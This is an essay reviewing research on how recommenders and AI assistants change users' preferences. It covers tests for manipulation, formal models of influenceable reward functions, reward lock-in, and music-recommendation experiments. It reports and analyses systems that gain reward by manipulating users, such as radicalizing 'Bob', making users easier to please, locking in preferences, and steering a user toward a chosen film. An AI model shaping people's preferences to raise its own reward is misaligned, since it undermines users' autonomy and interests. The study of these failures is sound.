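- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
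- **Harm:** on one definition, the person is worse off overall than if the system had not acted.

A feed might draw someone into a very long video series because people who have already spent hours on something tend to keep going. The test works well on this case. All four marks are present if the system planned this, the viewer doesn't realize it, and the evenings are wasted.

None of these marks alone separates legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. A math tutor has an incentive to change its students and may plan how to do so, but changing them is its job. Making organ donation the default works through people's inertia, often without their noticing, and many would call the result good. The remaining mark is harm, but to apply it we have to decide which changes make people worse off. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is a value judgment and will often be politically contentious.

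Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. Carroll and colleagues lean towards saying it must, because influence that someone knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Ashton and Franklin think a person can be manipulated while knowing exactly how the manipulation works. Streaks in language apps seem to support them, since many people know what a streak is for and still do a lesson at midnight to keep it going.

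### Authenticity

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) asks whether recommenders help people to be themselves. One part of authenticity, on his account, is acting on desires one wholeheartedly endorses, an idea he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Another is understanding oneself well enough to know which desires those are. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather paint, but who has to realize this before she can do anything about it.

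Brown thinks that current feeds are bad at serving endorsed desires because they learn mostly from behavior. A user who spends twelve seconds on a video may have enjoyed it, hated it, or been talking to their spouse. But feeds can help with self-understanding. The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and that Spotify had offered her a "sapphic" playlist, and she came to realize that she was bisexual. This is the best case for the test because, as Brown tells it, the recommendations prompted House to question her sexuality, but she reached the answer herself.

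Feeds can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women because of the neighborhood she is in. She wrongly concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her family to compensate. Farah fully endorses the desire she acts on, but her reason for acting on it is false.

Brown's second condition catches Farah's mistake, but Elsa is harder. She loves jazz and wholeheartedly approves of loving it. She may even know about the drugs and consider them sacred. Daniel does worse than Elsa on Frankfurt's condition during his first weeks of listening, because he wants to want jazz and mostly wants to go home. Any test that rewards harmony between what people want and what they want to want will mark down aspirants, whose wants are out of line because they are trying to change them. (Brown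 calls his account minimal and doesn't offer it as a complete theory.)

### Approval after the fact

One possible test is to ask people later whether they are glad they changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes such a condition among its limits on how AI may influence people. The test is appealing in cases like Daniel's. He resented some of those evenings at the time, and a system that went by his reactions then would have sent him home.

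Elsa's approval doesn't show that the change in her was legitimate, because the cult produced that approval too. Besides considering approval, Kanwal and Tran would limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, forbid it to make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and have it avoid setting a person's immediate wants against their deeper commitments. When it is unclear what someone wants, the system should keep their options open.

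Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people both before and after a change. Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on the site next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they changed. Elsa would probably have failed the earlier check. But that check would also have rejected some good changes, because people can't always approve in advance of something they don't yet appreciate.

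A change could be considered legitimate only if the person approves of it after calm, informed reflection. Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing those conditions is itself a preference about preferences. Some people feel most themselves when they are emotional, and they may not accept the judgments they make when calm.

### Four hard cases

The tests agree about Daniel and mostly disagree about cases like these:

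| Case | Direction and ability to stop | Preferences about change | Four marks | Authenticity | Later approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parent makes a child practice piano | Fails | Fails if the child objects | Open, so probably not manipulation | Unclear | Often passes |
| A patient chooses a medicine that changes their motives | Passes if they can stop | Passes | Passes | Usually passes | Usually passes |
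| Someone chooses a good change they can't stop midway | Fails in part | Passes | Passes | Usually passes | Passes |
| A feed narrows what a user sees, and the user is content | Fails | Has little to object to | Depends on what counts as harm | Passes on endorsement, fails on self-understanding | Passes |

Ammann says she wants to examine parenting and education in future work, and piano lessons show why they need examining. A child made to take lessons didn't choose them and can't quit, yet many adults are grateful for theirs. Others end up like Brown's lawyer. Callard's music student suggests one way to tell good pressure from bad. A treat for practicing can keep a child playing until they care about the music itself, or it can become their only reason to play, as the certificates did for some of the children with felt-tip pens. A good teacher would reduce the treats over time and eventually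 let the child quit if they want to.

Even so, parents have a responsibility for their children that a video company doesn't have for Finley, who is presumably an adult. If we accept forced piano practice because parents may decide for a child, that reason doesn't apply to companies.

An antidepressant can change what a person cares about without giving them any new reason to care. Most psychiatric treatment is still legitimate, because the patient knows what the drug is for, wants the change and can stop taking it. The use of drugs alone therefore can't be what made Elsa's change illegitimate. A patient's consent doesn't cover effects that nobody mentioned, such as recklessness.

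Consent at each step may not be enough either. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1% more like a murderer. Once he has taken it, he minds the next pill slightly less. Similarly, a user who willingly taps on each video could end up with preferences they would have rejected at the start.

A change in what someone wants may be good even if there is no way back, just as crossing a rope bridge may be a good idea even if it is dangerous to stop in the middle. One example is having a child, which the philosopher L. A. Paul counts among "transformative experiences" that change people's values in ways they can't fully foresee. Ammann accepts that her test will reject some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone involved.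 She would rather lose those benefits than accept the risks of going without the test.

The ability to stop seems to matter most when the person never made an informed decision to start. New parents can't undo their choice, but they usually know it is momentous, whereas Finley opened an app to pass ten minutes. The duty to let people stop is therefore stronger when a system changes them without their consent.

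Suppose a feed gradually drops long documentaries because short clips get more views. A user who used to enjoy documentaries now says that clips are all they want, and means it. The social theorist Jon Elster called wants like this adaptive preferences. His model was the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes, comes to think they are sour, and stops wanting them without intending to or noticing. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their desires to suit their circumstances.

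This is the hardest case for any test that relies on the user's own opinion, because the process that narrowed the user's life also stopped them from objecting to it. Elster suggested looking at what happens when the options return. A preference for clips should survive if it came from learning something about clips and documentaries, but it will tend to reverse if the person has only adapted. Still, nearly everyone adapts to what is available, and people who grew up without opera have not necessarily suffered an injustice. An outsider who dismisses someone's contentment as mere adaptation could be wrong and may insult them.

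### Can meta-preferences be shaped too?

Ashton and Franklin raise a problem for their own proposal. A recommender that had to respect people's meta-preferences could change those first. For example, it might show Finley flattering videos about people who let an algorithm surprise them. Once Finley wanted to be that kind of person, the recommender could change Finley's other preferences and still meet the requirement.

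They reply that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. They concede that nobody knows how easily a system could change meta-preferences, and the reply gets weaker the longer people use a system. Asking people about their preferences over meta-preferences doesn't help, because a system might influence those too.

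This makes it unsafe to rely only on what people say they want, at any level, but their wishes are still useful evidence. For example, the jazz videos can't have altered a record of what Finley wanted before they started. Ammann's test also applies to changes in meta-preferences, as it does to changes in taste. We can ask whether Finley knew that the admiring videos were having this effect and could have avoided them.

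### Do only instrumental values change?

Another objection is that what people ultimately value never changes, or at least never should, and that they only find better ways of getting it. Someone who wants the yellow box on the table because they think it contains chocolate will lose interest when they learn that it is empty, but they will like chocolate as much as before. Perhaps Garry, who learns to love poetry, has likewise discovered that poetry is a good source of pleasure. Stigler and Becker explained a growing love of music in much the same way.

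Ammann answers that we can invent a deeper value to explain any change. We can explain a love of chocolate by a love of tasty food, and that by a love of pleasure. But we couldn't have predicted from Garry's love of pleasure whether he would take to poetry or jazz. She also thinks this way of talking makes new values harder to acquire. If Garry's friend Harriet described poetry as an effective way to seek pleasure, he would be less likely to pick up a book than if she told him what she loved about poetry.

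A defender could reply that a theory may be true without predicting much or inspiring anyone. But even if the objection to the theory is right, it changes little here. A feed could still give people false beliefs about what will satisfy them, or make it hard for them to notice when something doesn't. We would still have to ask how the feed changed their instrumental values, and the same examples would come up again.

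### Where the tests agree

None of these tests prohibits influence, and a change doesn't fail any of them merely because a company profits from it. Daniel's change passes them all. A change would fail them all if the person would have refused it beforehand, a system brought it about in secret and against their interests, they couldn't stop it, and they regret it once they understand it. The tests' results differ when some of these features are missing, especially when the person ends up content.

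They also support much the same demands on a company, for different reasons. People can't correct their course, consent, recognize a hidden influence, understand themselves or give informed approval unless they can find out what is changing them. The explanation has to be specific. Brown notes that telling someone "users like you" enjoyed a post is useless unless they learn whether "like you" refers to their behavior or their neighborhood. If Farah had been given a specific explanation, she might still be seeing her family.

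People also need a way to act on what they learn, and a "not interested" button that works for a day isn't enough. But a feed that showed people only what they asked for would fail them too, since House would probably never have asked for the playlist. Brown suggests that a recommender could tell people about a pattern in what they watch and ask whether they would like more of it. In Finley's case, it could ask in the second week, "You seem to be watching a lot of jazz. Would you like more, less, or something to help you hear what the musicians are doing?"

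## Whose preferences count when the system changes them

Suppose Finley is asked, two weeks into using a feed, whether it should show more jazz, and has barely heard any. A year later Finley might answer differently, partly because of what the feed has shown since, and the designers would have to decide which answer to follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized that decision mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and compared eight ways of making it. They found that each one either risks influence people might well object to or is so cautious that it also rules out useful influence.

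### A model in which the user can change

Researchers usually describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the chances of moving from one state to another, and one fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with a family of them, one for each frame of mind the user might be in. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

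- S is the set of possible states of the world, and s is the current one.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, and a is the one it takes.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the user could end up in, and θ is the current one.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world will next be in state s′ and the user in state θ′, given the current states and the system's action.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a user in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

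A cognitive state includes anything that affects the user's judgment, such as moods, beliefs and preferences. Users can also judge steps they would take in a different state. A sober person, for example, can say what they think of a waiter who keeps refilling their glass when they are drunk.

A run of H steps produces a trajectory, ξ, which records every state and action. To train the system, its designers need a rule, U(ξ), that turns the trajectory into one number, and in choosing U they choose whose scores to use. Even if they treat the user's tastes as part of the world and write a single reward function, they still have to decide which version of the user scores each step.

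The model also needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing, and say that a system influences the user if the user's cognitive states would probably develop differently under that policy. This definition counts accidental side effects as influence. The baseline is also hard to apply to a feed, which has to show something. In an example about clickbait, they treat ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

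### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and he stays one for as long as they keep coming. If the system does nothing for a step, he goes back to his old self. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy videos |
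|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, much as a recommender adds up clicks. Over two steps, doing nothing totals 20 and showing the videos totals −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 30 and showing the videos totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The first video step scores 110 points less than doing nothing and each later one scores 90 more, so influencing Bob gives the higher total whenever there are three or more steps.

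The total of 100 mixes scores from Bob as he is now with scores from the conspiracy theorist he would become. The current Bob would give those three steps of videos −300, and the conspiracy theorist would give them +300. No policy is best by both sets of scores, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

Adding up the scores makes sense only if a point means the same thing to both Bobs. Someone could argue that if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step at minus a million. But the other Bob could then raise his own scores, and the model gives no way to tell which of them is exaggerating.

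The numbers and transitions in Bob's case also fit a listener who finds jazz dull, with jazz concerts in place of the videos. His AI assistant can book a concert or leave the evening free. At first he scores a free evening at 10 and a concert at −100. After one concert he begins to love jazz, and from then on he scores concerts at 100 and free evenings at −100. Three concerts earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while three free evenings earn 30. Yet most people who object to what happens to Bob would probably be glad for this listener.

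The retelling is a little strained, because a single free evening makes the listener bored by jazz again. The psychologists would call this only a situational interest. We could fix this by making his change permanent, but then we could make Bob's permanent too, and the two stories would still match.

Carroll and colleagues tell an alternative story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She dislikes nudges when she is tired but wants them once she is energized. Carroll and colleagues argue from the two stories that the correct behavior may be impossible to identify from the mathematical structure alone.

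They rate leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, since she may have every right not to be bothered. The same doubt applies to the jazz listener if the assistant books concerts against his wishes, whereas Daniel chose to go to his. The verdict on Diana is therefore not a complete reversal, but the argument doesn't need one. If two cases with identical numbers deserve different treatment, a rule based only on the numbers must get at least one of them wrong.

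One objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different and should include it. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts from real users. They do suggest letting people score the change from one cognitive state to another, which would let Bob object to the conversion itself. The model also doesn't separately represent the facts that Ammann's test depends on, such as whether the listener directed the process and could have stopped it. To tell cultivation from tampering, an auditor therefore needs to know how a change came about as well as how much each version of the user likes the result.

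### Eight answers

The eight objectives differ in whose evaluation they use:

| Objective | Whose evaluation it uses | What influence it rewards | What it would do to a budding interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each step, as they are then | Any change that raises later scores enough to repay its cost | Feed it if the horizon is long enough, and feed a craving just as readily |
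| Final | The user at the end, judging every step | Any change that leaves the user approving of what happened | Push it from the start, however the user feels along the way |
| Initial | The user at the start, judging every step | Keeping the user's first tastes, or any change that serves them | Hold it back unless the user already values the subject |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | Any change that serves the tastes they would have had | Serve it if it would have grown anyway, and otherwise neglect it |
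| Constrained real-time | The user at each step, but only under policies that leave their development as it would have been | None | Serve it without helping it grow |
| Myopic | The user now, judging only the next step | Changes that pay immediately | Drop it at the first dull clip |
| Privileged | One set of values that the designers select | Any change that serves those values | Help it if those values favor the subject |
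| ParetoUD | Every version of the user that could come about | Only changes that no version scores below inaction | Help it only if even the bored beginner agrees |

With a horizon of three or more, a system optimizing the real-time or final objective books concerts for the bored listener. He stays home under natural shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD, and also under the initial and myopic objectives if he starts out bored. Under the privileged objective, the outcome depends on which version of him the designers favor. Each objective must give the same result for Bob as for the listener, so the ones that protect Bob also keep the listener away from jazz.

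Several of these objectives resemble existing practice, though the comparisons are loose. Recommenders that add up clicks over many steps come closest to the real-time objective. When a company tunes a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished replies, the method resembles the final objective if each word counts as a step, and the myopic one if each reply does. (Carroll's earlier work on recommenders used something like the natural-shifts objective.)

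The real-time objective can even favor influence that every version of the user opposes. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the user at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. The influenced user scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction, but the influenced one scores each option 20 points higher. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the user twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A feed that counts likes could gain in the same way by making people more willing to like posts. The researchers would respect the user's wish to be left alone, since both versions share it, even though one might think it good to make someone easier to please.

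The final objective depends only on approval after the fact, so it is even more permissive than the real-time objective. In Bob's case, it favors the videos at a horizon of one, because a single step is enough to change Bob into someone who approves of that step.

### Lock-in

If the objective is based on the user's initial preferences, the system can't improve its score by changing the standard it is judged by, but it can still gain by keeping the user's preferences as they were. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his preferences. It will keep showing him videos, and if he returns to his earlier views, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the record may not help, because a locked-in Bob will ask for more of the same videos.

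One of their examples, in which a person and a robot cook together in a video game, closely resembles a budding interest. At first the player enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but each onion they put in a pot makes them like handling onions more. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has an incentive to keep the player from ever picking up an onion, even when using onions would raise the team's score. A recommender working on the same principle might avoid showing a comedy fan the first jazz clip.

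The initial objective can also lead a system to change people in ways they come to hate. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then finds he can't stand the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to. A system that keeps pushing aspiring jazz pianists toward their original ambition could make the same mistake.

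Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show how lock-in can happen gradually. Their model represents the user's values as V, an assistant's record of those values as M, and the values that would suit the user's current circumstances as E:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its record, w is how quickly the user learns from circumstances, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates the record. If E moves at a steady speed v, the user eventually trails behind it by

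lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the researchers' default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40v, compared with 20v for someone with no assistant. Increasing λ tenfold reduces the lag to 22v. The user may not notice the problem, because the gap between V and M settles at v/λ however strongly the assistant pulls. The record therefore seems just as accurate when the assistant is holding the user back, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

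The model assumes, but doesn't test, that assistants pull people towards their past values, and these results follow from that assumption. One proposed remedy is to weaken the pull when the user's values are far from E. But somebody would then have to judge which values suit the user's circumstances, which is no easier than deciding which changes are good for them.

### Why the safest criterion may permit only inaction

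The ParetoUD objective is the most cautious attempt to allow good influence. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the total score the user in state θ would expect to give policy π, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the user must find the system at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass, the system must use one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for the rest. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a similar test for nudges, based on whether people would approve of the nudge both before and after it.

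This gives each version of the user a veto. Bob currently scores inaction at 10 per step and videos at −100, so he rejects any policy that includes a video. The bored listener rejects every concert for the same reason, although the jazz lover he could become would score those free evenings at −100. In both cases, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers might then reconsider whether to build the system at all.

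The criterion does allow some help. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they and the present Taylor all think staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage either choice.

Whether the criterion allows an interest to grow may depend on how we find out what a beginner wants. If we score Daniel by how much he enjoys his first few concerts, he will be bored and the criterion will rule out the rest. But he will probably say yes if we ask whether he wants help learning to like jazz. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would extract from them, so whether a beginner like Daniel gets any help could depend on which method is used.

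ParetoUD can also permit influence that looks wrong. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. The researchers calculate that ParetoUD favors this, and they mark the result as hard to assess. Each version of Charlie compares only amounts of water, so ParetoUD doesn't count his anxiety as a harm.

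### What the horizon can and can't fix

A longer horizon gives a system more time to recover the reward it gives up to influence a user. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for settings with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back once the user has changed. Suppose the changed user's scores under some policy have a higher long-run average than any policy could achieve without the change. Then, with a long enough horizon, every policy that is best by the real-time objective will change the user, because the reward given up to make the change is fixed while the extra reward keeps accumulating. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can change back, but similar arithmetic applies to him.

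The theorem applies to teaching as well as manipulation. Suppose the listener needs ten boring concerts, rather than one, before he begins to love jazz. Those ten concerts score 10 × 110 = 1,100 points less than ten free evenings, and each later concert scores 90 points more than a free evening. The system needs 13 later concerts to more than make up the loss, so it must plan at least 23 evenings in advance. With a shorter horizon, it would leave him at home. It would also leave Bob alone if his conversion took ten steps, so limiting the horizon to prevent slow radicalization also prevents slow teaching.

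A system with a short planning horizon can still influence users when doing so brings an immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes people trust the feed less later. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, a system that plans one step ahead shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it, while one that keeps planning at least two steps ahead shows only news. But there may be no simple cutoff between safe and unsafe horizons. In another of their examples, influencing the user is the best policy for horizons from 6 to 15, but not for shorter or longer ones.

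It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Such a system appears to make one choice at a time, but the watch time it predicts also depends on its later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the company keeps retraining the predictor on data from the latest version of the system, the system can approach the best long-horizon policy. This requires accurate predictions and a fairly stable environment, which a real platform may not have. Still, an auditor should check the time span the metric covers as well as how many steps ahead the training code optimizes.

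### Limits on how preferences may change

*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, proposes a system that aims to improve the user's well-being, as best it can estimate it, using only policies that keep the development of the user's preferences within certain limits. The system doesn't pick one version of the user to serve. The user's preference state, θ_t, has four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The model represents the user's beliefs, b_t, and the state of the world, x_t, separately from these preferences. It also separates the system's actions from how the interface presents them, which designers and institutions control.

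Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints and give formulas for four:

| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ D_coh(θ_t, x_t, b_t) ≤ ε_coh | Conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays within a tolerance |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_end) ≤ ε_refl | At the end, the user isn't too dissatisfied with the whole course of events, τ |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ_t ≤ B, and every Δ_t ≤ δ_max | Preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline |
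| Epistemic integrity | expected error(b_{t+1}) ≤ error(b_t) | No factual belief that shapes preferences is expected to become less accurate |
| Empowerment | None given | The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it protects their options |

In the first row, D_coh measures how much the layers disagree, and γ, which is at most 1, can give distant conflicts less weight. In the third row, Δ_t is the distance between the average θ_t under the system's policy and the average under a baseline policy, π₀.

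Tracking beliefs lets the model distinguish Bob's case from the jazz listener's. Conspiracy videos would probably leave Bob with more false beliefs, while a concert needn't mislead anyone. But this approach misses tampering that doesn't create false beliefs. The drugs that made Elsa love jazz needn't have given her any, and a feed can make people crave short clips without misleading them. Reflective endorsement wouldn't identify Elsa's case as tampering either, since she approves of the result.

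Some of the constraints could also count against good changes. Inner coherence counts against aspirants like Daniel, much as Frankfurt's condition does, though tolerances could allow for this. The formula for epistemic integrity has no tolerance, so it could count against a teacher's helpful simplification if it made a belief slightly less accurate for a week.

Bounded influence has a more serious problem for anyone trying to cultivate an interest, because it sums the distance from the baseline over every step. Suppose the baseline is no intervention, B is 1.5, and δ_max is 0.6. A craze that shifts someone's preferences by 0.5 for two weeks and then vanishes uses 1.0 of the budget. A weaker interest that shifts them by 0.2 for ten weeks uses 2.0 and breaks the limit. The formula penalizes an interest for lasting unless B is large enough.

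The choice of baseline can reverse this result. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. Against that baseline, an app that develops a student's interests as a tutor would shows no divergence, while an app that leaves them unchanged does. The formula also compares averages, so it might register no influence from a policy that is equally likely to push someone left or right by the same amount.

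So a great deal depends on who sets ε_coh, ε_refl, B, δ_max and π₀. Kanwal and Tran describe these as modeling decisions that reflect both evidence and values, but they leave them open and don't say who should make them. They warn that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as addiction or discrimination. They also think systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements.

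By default, the company would probably set the limits, because it runs the system and holds the data needed to estimate θ_t. A company that profits from engagement would have a reason to choose a large B. It could also use last year's feed as the baseline, so that any change the old feed was already causing would count as zero. A regulator could require a different baseline, and a school could require a comparison with a tutor. Users could also make some of these choices. Finley might allow a lot of influence on music and almost none on politics, ideally deciding this before the feed has had much chance to affect the decision.

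## What recommendations have been shown to do to people's tastes

Limiting how much a feed may change someone's preferences is only worthwhile if feeds can change them. Simulations can't show this, because whoever writes the simulation decides how its users respond. A few experiments have tested real people, mostly with music, which is quick to sample and easy to log.

### Star ratings and the price of a song

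In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues report three experiments in which people said how much they would pay for digital songs. Each song came with a star rating, presented as a personal recommendation. In the first experiment the ratings were random, but they affected what people would pay, even after the researchers controlled for preferences and demographic differences. The Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015) puts the effect at 10 to 15% for each extra star. If the increases compound, someone would pay between a third and a half more for a song rated five stars than for the same song rated two.

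Low (2018) reports that recommendations changed what people would pay even for songs they had just listened to. Anchoring, in which people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, explains this better than the idea that people took the stars as information about songs they didn't know. The same researchers had used the word "anchoring" in the title of a 2013 paper on whether recommenders manipulate preferences.

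The experiments therefore show that star ratings anchored people's judgments rather than changed their tastes. The price someone names on the spot might reflect momentary liking, which belongs at most to the earliest phase of interest. The researchers measured prices and did not check whether people played the five-star songs again a week later without seeing the ratings.

Anchoring can still distort a recommender's data about its users. The Carlson School also describes research in which people reported liking songs, TV shows and jokes more when these came with a high rating. Suppose Finley would have given a song three stars, but gives it three and a half after seeing a predicted rating of four. The company's records now overstate how much Finley likes the song, so the system recommends more like it, and the records can then show a growing taste that Finley doesn't have.

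### Four weeks of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, came closer to measuring taste. For twelve weeks, they followed 110 Spotify users in Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't often listen to electronic music. Participants received recommendations only in the middle four weeks, when they heard a three-minute mix of four tracks each weekday. Half of them got a different style of electronic music every day, while the other half got only trance. The researchers questioned everyone one last time four weeks after the recommendations ended.

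To measure openness to electronic music, the researchers asked participants whether they would listen to an hour of it at each of five frequencies, from once a month to every day, and counted the yes answers. To measure implicit associations, they had participants sort pleasant words, unpleasant words and the names of electronic genres as fast as they could. Participants' speed indicated whether they linked the genres with pleasant or unpleasant things.

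Among the 94 people who took part often enough to analyze, openness rose slightly right after the four weeks of music (p = 0.05). A month later, it no longer differed significantly from its starting level (p = 0.16). The median was four yeses out of five throughout, so scores had little room to rise. Implicit associations moved slightly towards neutral and remained there a month later. The variety of the music made no detectable difference to either measure.

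The openness results do not support Porcaro and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of exposure may have long-term effects on attitudes. Both groups heard electronic music, so the study had no unexposed group for comparison. Even the short-lived rise in openness could have come from participants answering the same questions every week or wanting to please the researchers.

Variety did increase curiosity. After each mix, people could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group did so, compared with 9 in the trance group. The varied group seems to have liked its mixes a little less (p = 0.10), so a feed that learned from likes would probably have settled on trance. But some people in the varied group opened the playlists even after sessions that most of the group disliked, which fits the four-phase model, in which even disgust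 can trigger an interest.

Some of what people learned also lasted. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly has acoustic instruments. After the twenty mixes only about half did, and the figure was much the same a month later. The trance group's answers barely changed, as one would expect, because trance rarely uses acoustic instruments. The questionnaire covered three other musical features and none showed such a change, so chance may have played a part. Still, over the month without recommendations, people's knowledge of the music seems to have faded less than their willingness to hear it.

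At the end of the study, participants also rated how open they had been beforehand (2.9 out of 5 on average) and how open they were now (3.5). But their answers during the twelve weeks showed no significant change. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but people may have remembered a bigger change than had taken place. A platform that asks users whether it has broadened their tastes could get answers that overstate its effect.

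Opening a playlist suggests a triggered situational interest, and a month of mixes is long enough to see whether that interest holds while the recommendations continue. The final questionnaire could have detected a more lasting interest, but it covered what people were willing to do rather than what they did. The researchers had also planned to log everyone's listening on Spotify, but technical problems left them with logs from 66 people, which they used to describe participants' habits rather than to compare listening before and after.

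### Six weeks in a genre of one's own choosing

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, let people decide which taste to develop. Each participant picked one of 13 genres to explore and received a playlist from it. The program scored each candidate song as

score = w × fit with the user's current taste + (1 − w) × how typical the song is of the genre

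For the first playlist, the researchers randomly assigned some people a w of 0.8, which kept the playlist close to what they already liked, and others a w of 0.2. From the second session on, participants could change w with a slider. The analysis included 338 people who completed at least two sessions, 251 of whom completed all four over six weeks.

The starting value influenced where people put the slider in the second session, but the effect faded after that. On average, people ended up at around 0.6, wherever they had started. They also listened less as the weeks passed. After the first session, 86% said they had played their playlist more than once, compared with 55% after the third. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers didn't invite some of the least engaged participants back for the last two sessions.

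By the final session, the tracks people played most on Spotify had moved slightly closer to their chosen genre in energy, mood, danceability and acousticness. Liang and Willemsen say they can't tell whether their tool caused this. The random starting values provide a little evidence that it did. People whose first playlist was more typical of the genre moved further, and outside events are unlikely to explain a difference between random groups.

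But the researchers had saved the playlists to people's Spotify accounts and asked them to listen, so the most-played tracks may partly reflect that request. Daily Spotify users showed a smaller shift, as one would expect if they played the few assigned songs alongside a lot of other music.

This study could detect a maintained situational interest, which continues with outside support. The results also hint at a more developed interest, because after each session more than a quarter of participants said they had used the playlist to find other artists or songs in the genre, for instance by looking up related artists. The study did not measure whether they kept doing so once the playlists stopped.

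### Small steps from the familiar

*Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025) compared recommenders that take people straight to a new genre with ones that approach it gradually. Participants, some of whom worked for a music video platform, each chose 20 songs they liked and a genre they wanted to get to know. They then went through six batches of 20 songs over up to two weeks.

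Six people got songs from the target genre from the start. The program led the other fifteen there in small steps. It linked every song to its ten most similar songs and traced paths through these links from each person's favorites to the target genre. For seven of the fifteen, it also used their likes and dislikes to favor the paths they were responding to well.

The people who took small steps toward the target genre liked 34% of the songs they heard from it, compared with 12% for those who went straight to it. They also ended up liking the genre much more (4.9 against 1.9 on a seven-point scale). Those who went straight to it reported liking it more at first, but this soon declined. Adapting to feedback seemed to help a little more, though the groups were too small to be sure. The small-step groups also liked three times as many songs overall, but this is less impressive because their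 early songs resembled ones they already loved.

These results come from the 21 of 30 participants who finished. Like the previous study, this one could detect an interest that lasted while the recommendations continued, and it reports no follow-up after they ended.

People seem to take a similar route on their own. In *Familiarizing with Music*, Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025) combined a survey with listening records from the streaming service Deezer. Listeners began exploring an unfamiliar genre through its more popular and less typical tracks, then moved towards less popular and more typical ones. The data are observational, and Deezer's recommendations may have shaped some of these routes.

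### Leading a user to a chosen target

Other researchers use small steps to lead people to something chosen for them. *Influential Recommender System* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical platform that wants Eric to watch *The Notebook*, a romance. Eric has just watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, so he would probably ignore it. The system therefore offers him *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*. *Avatar* has a love story and the same director as *Titanic*, which the system offers next. After *Titanic*, *The Notebook* seems a natural choice. Zhu and colleagues suggest that businesses could use such a system to draw attention to promotions and new arrivals.

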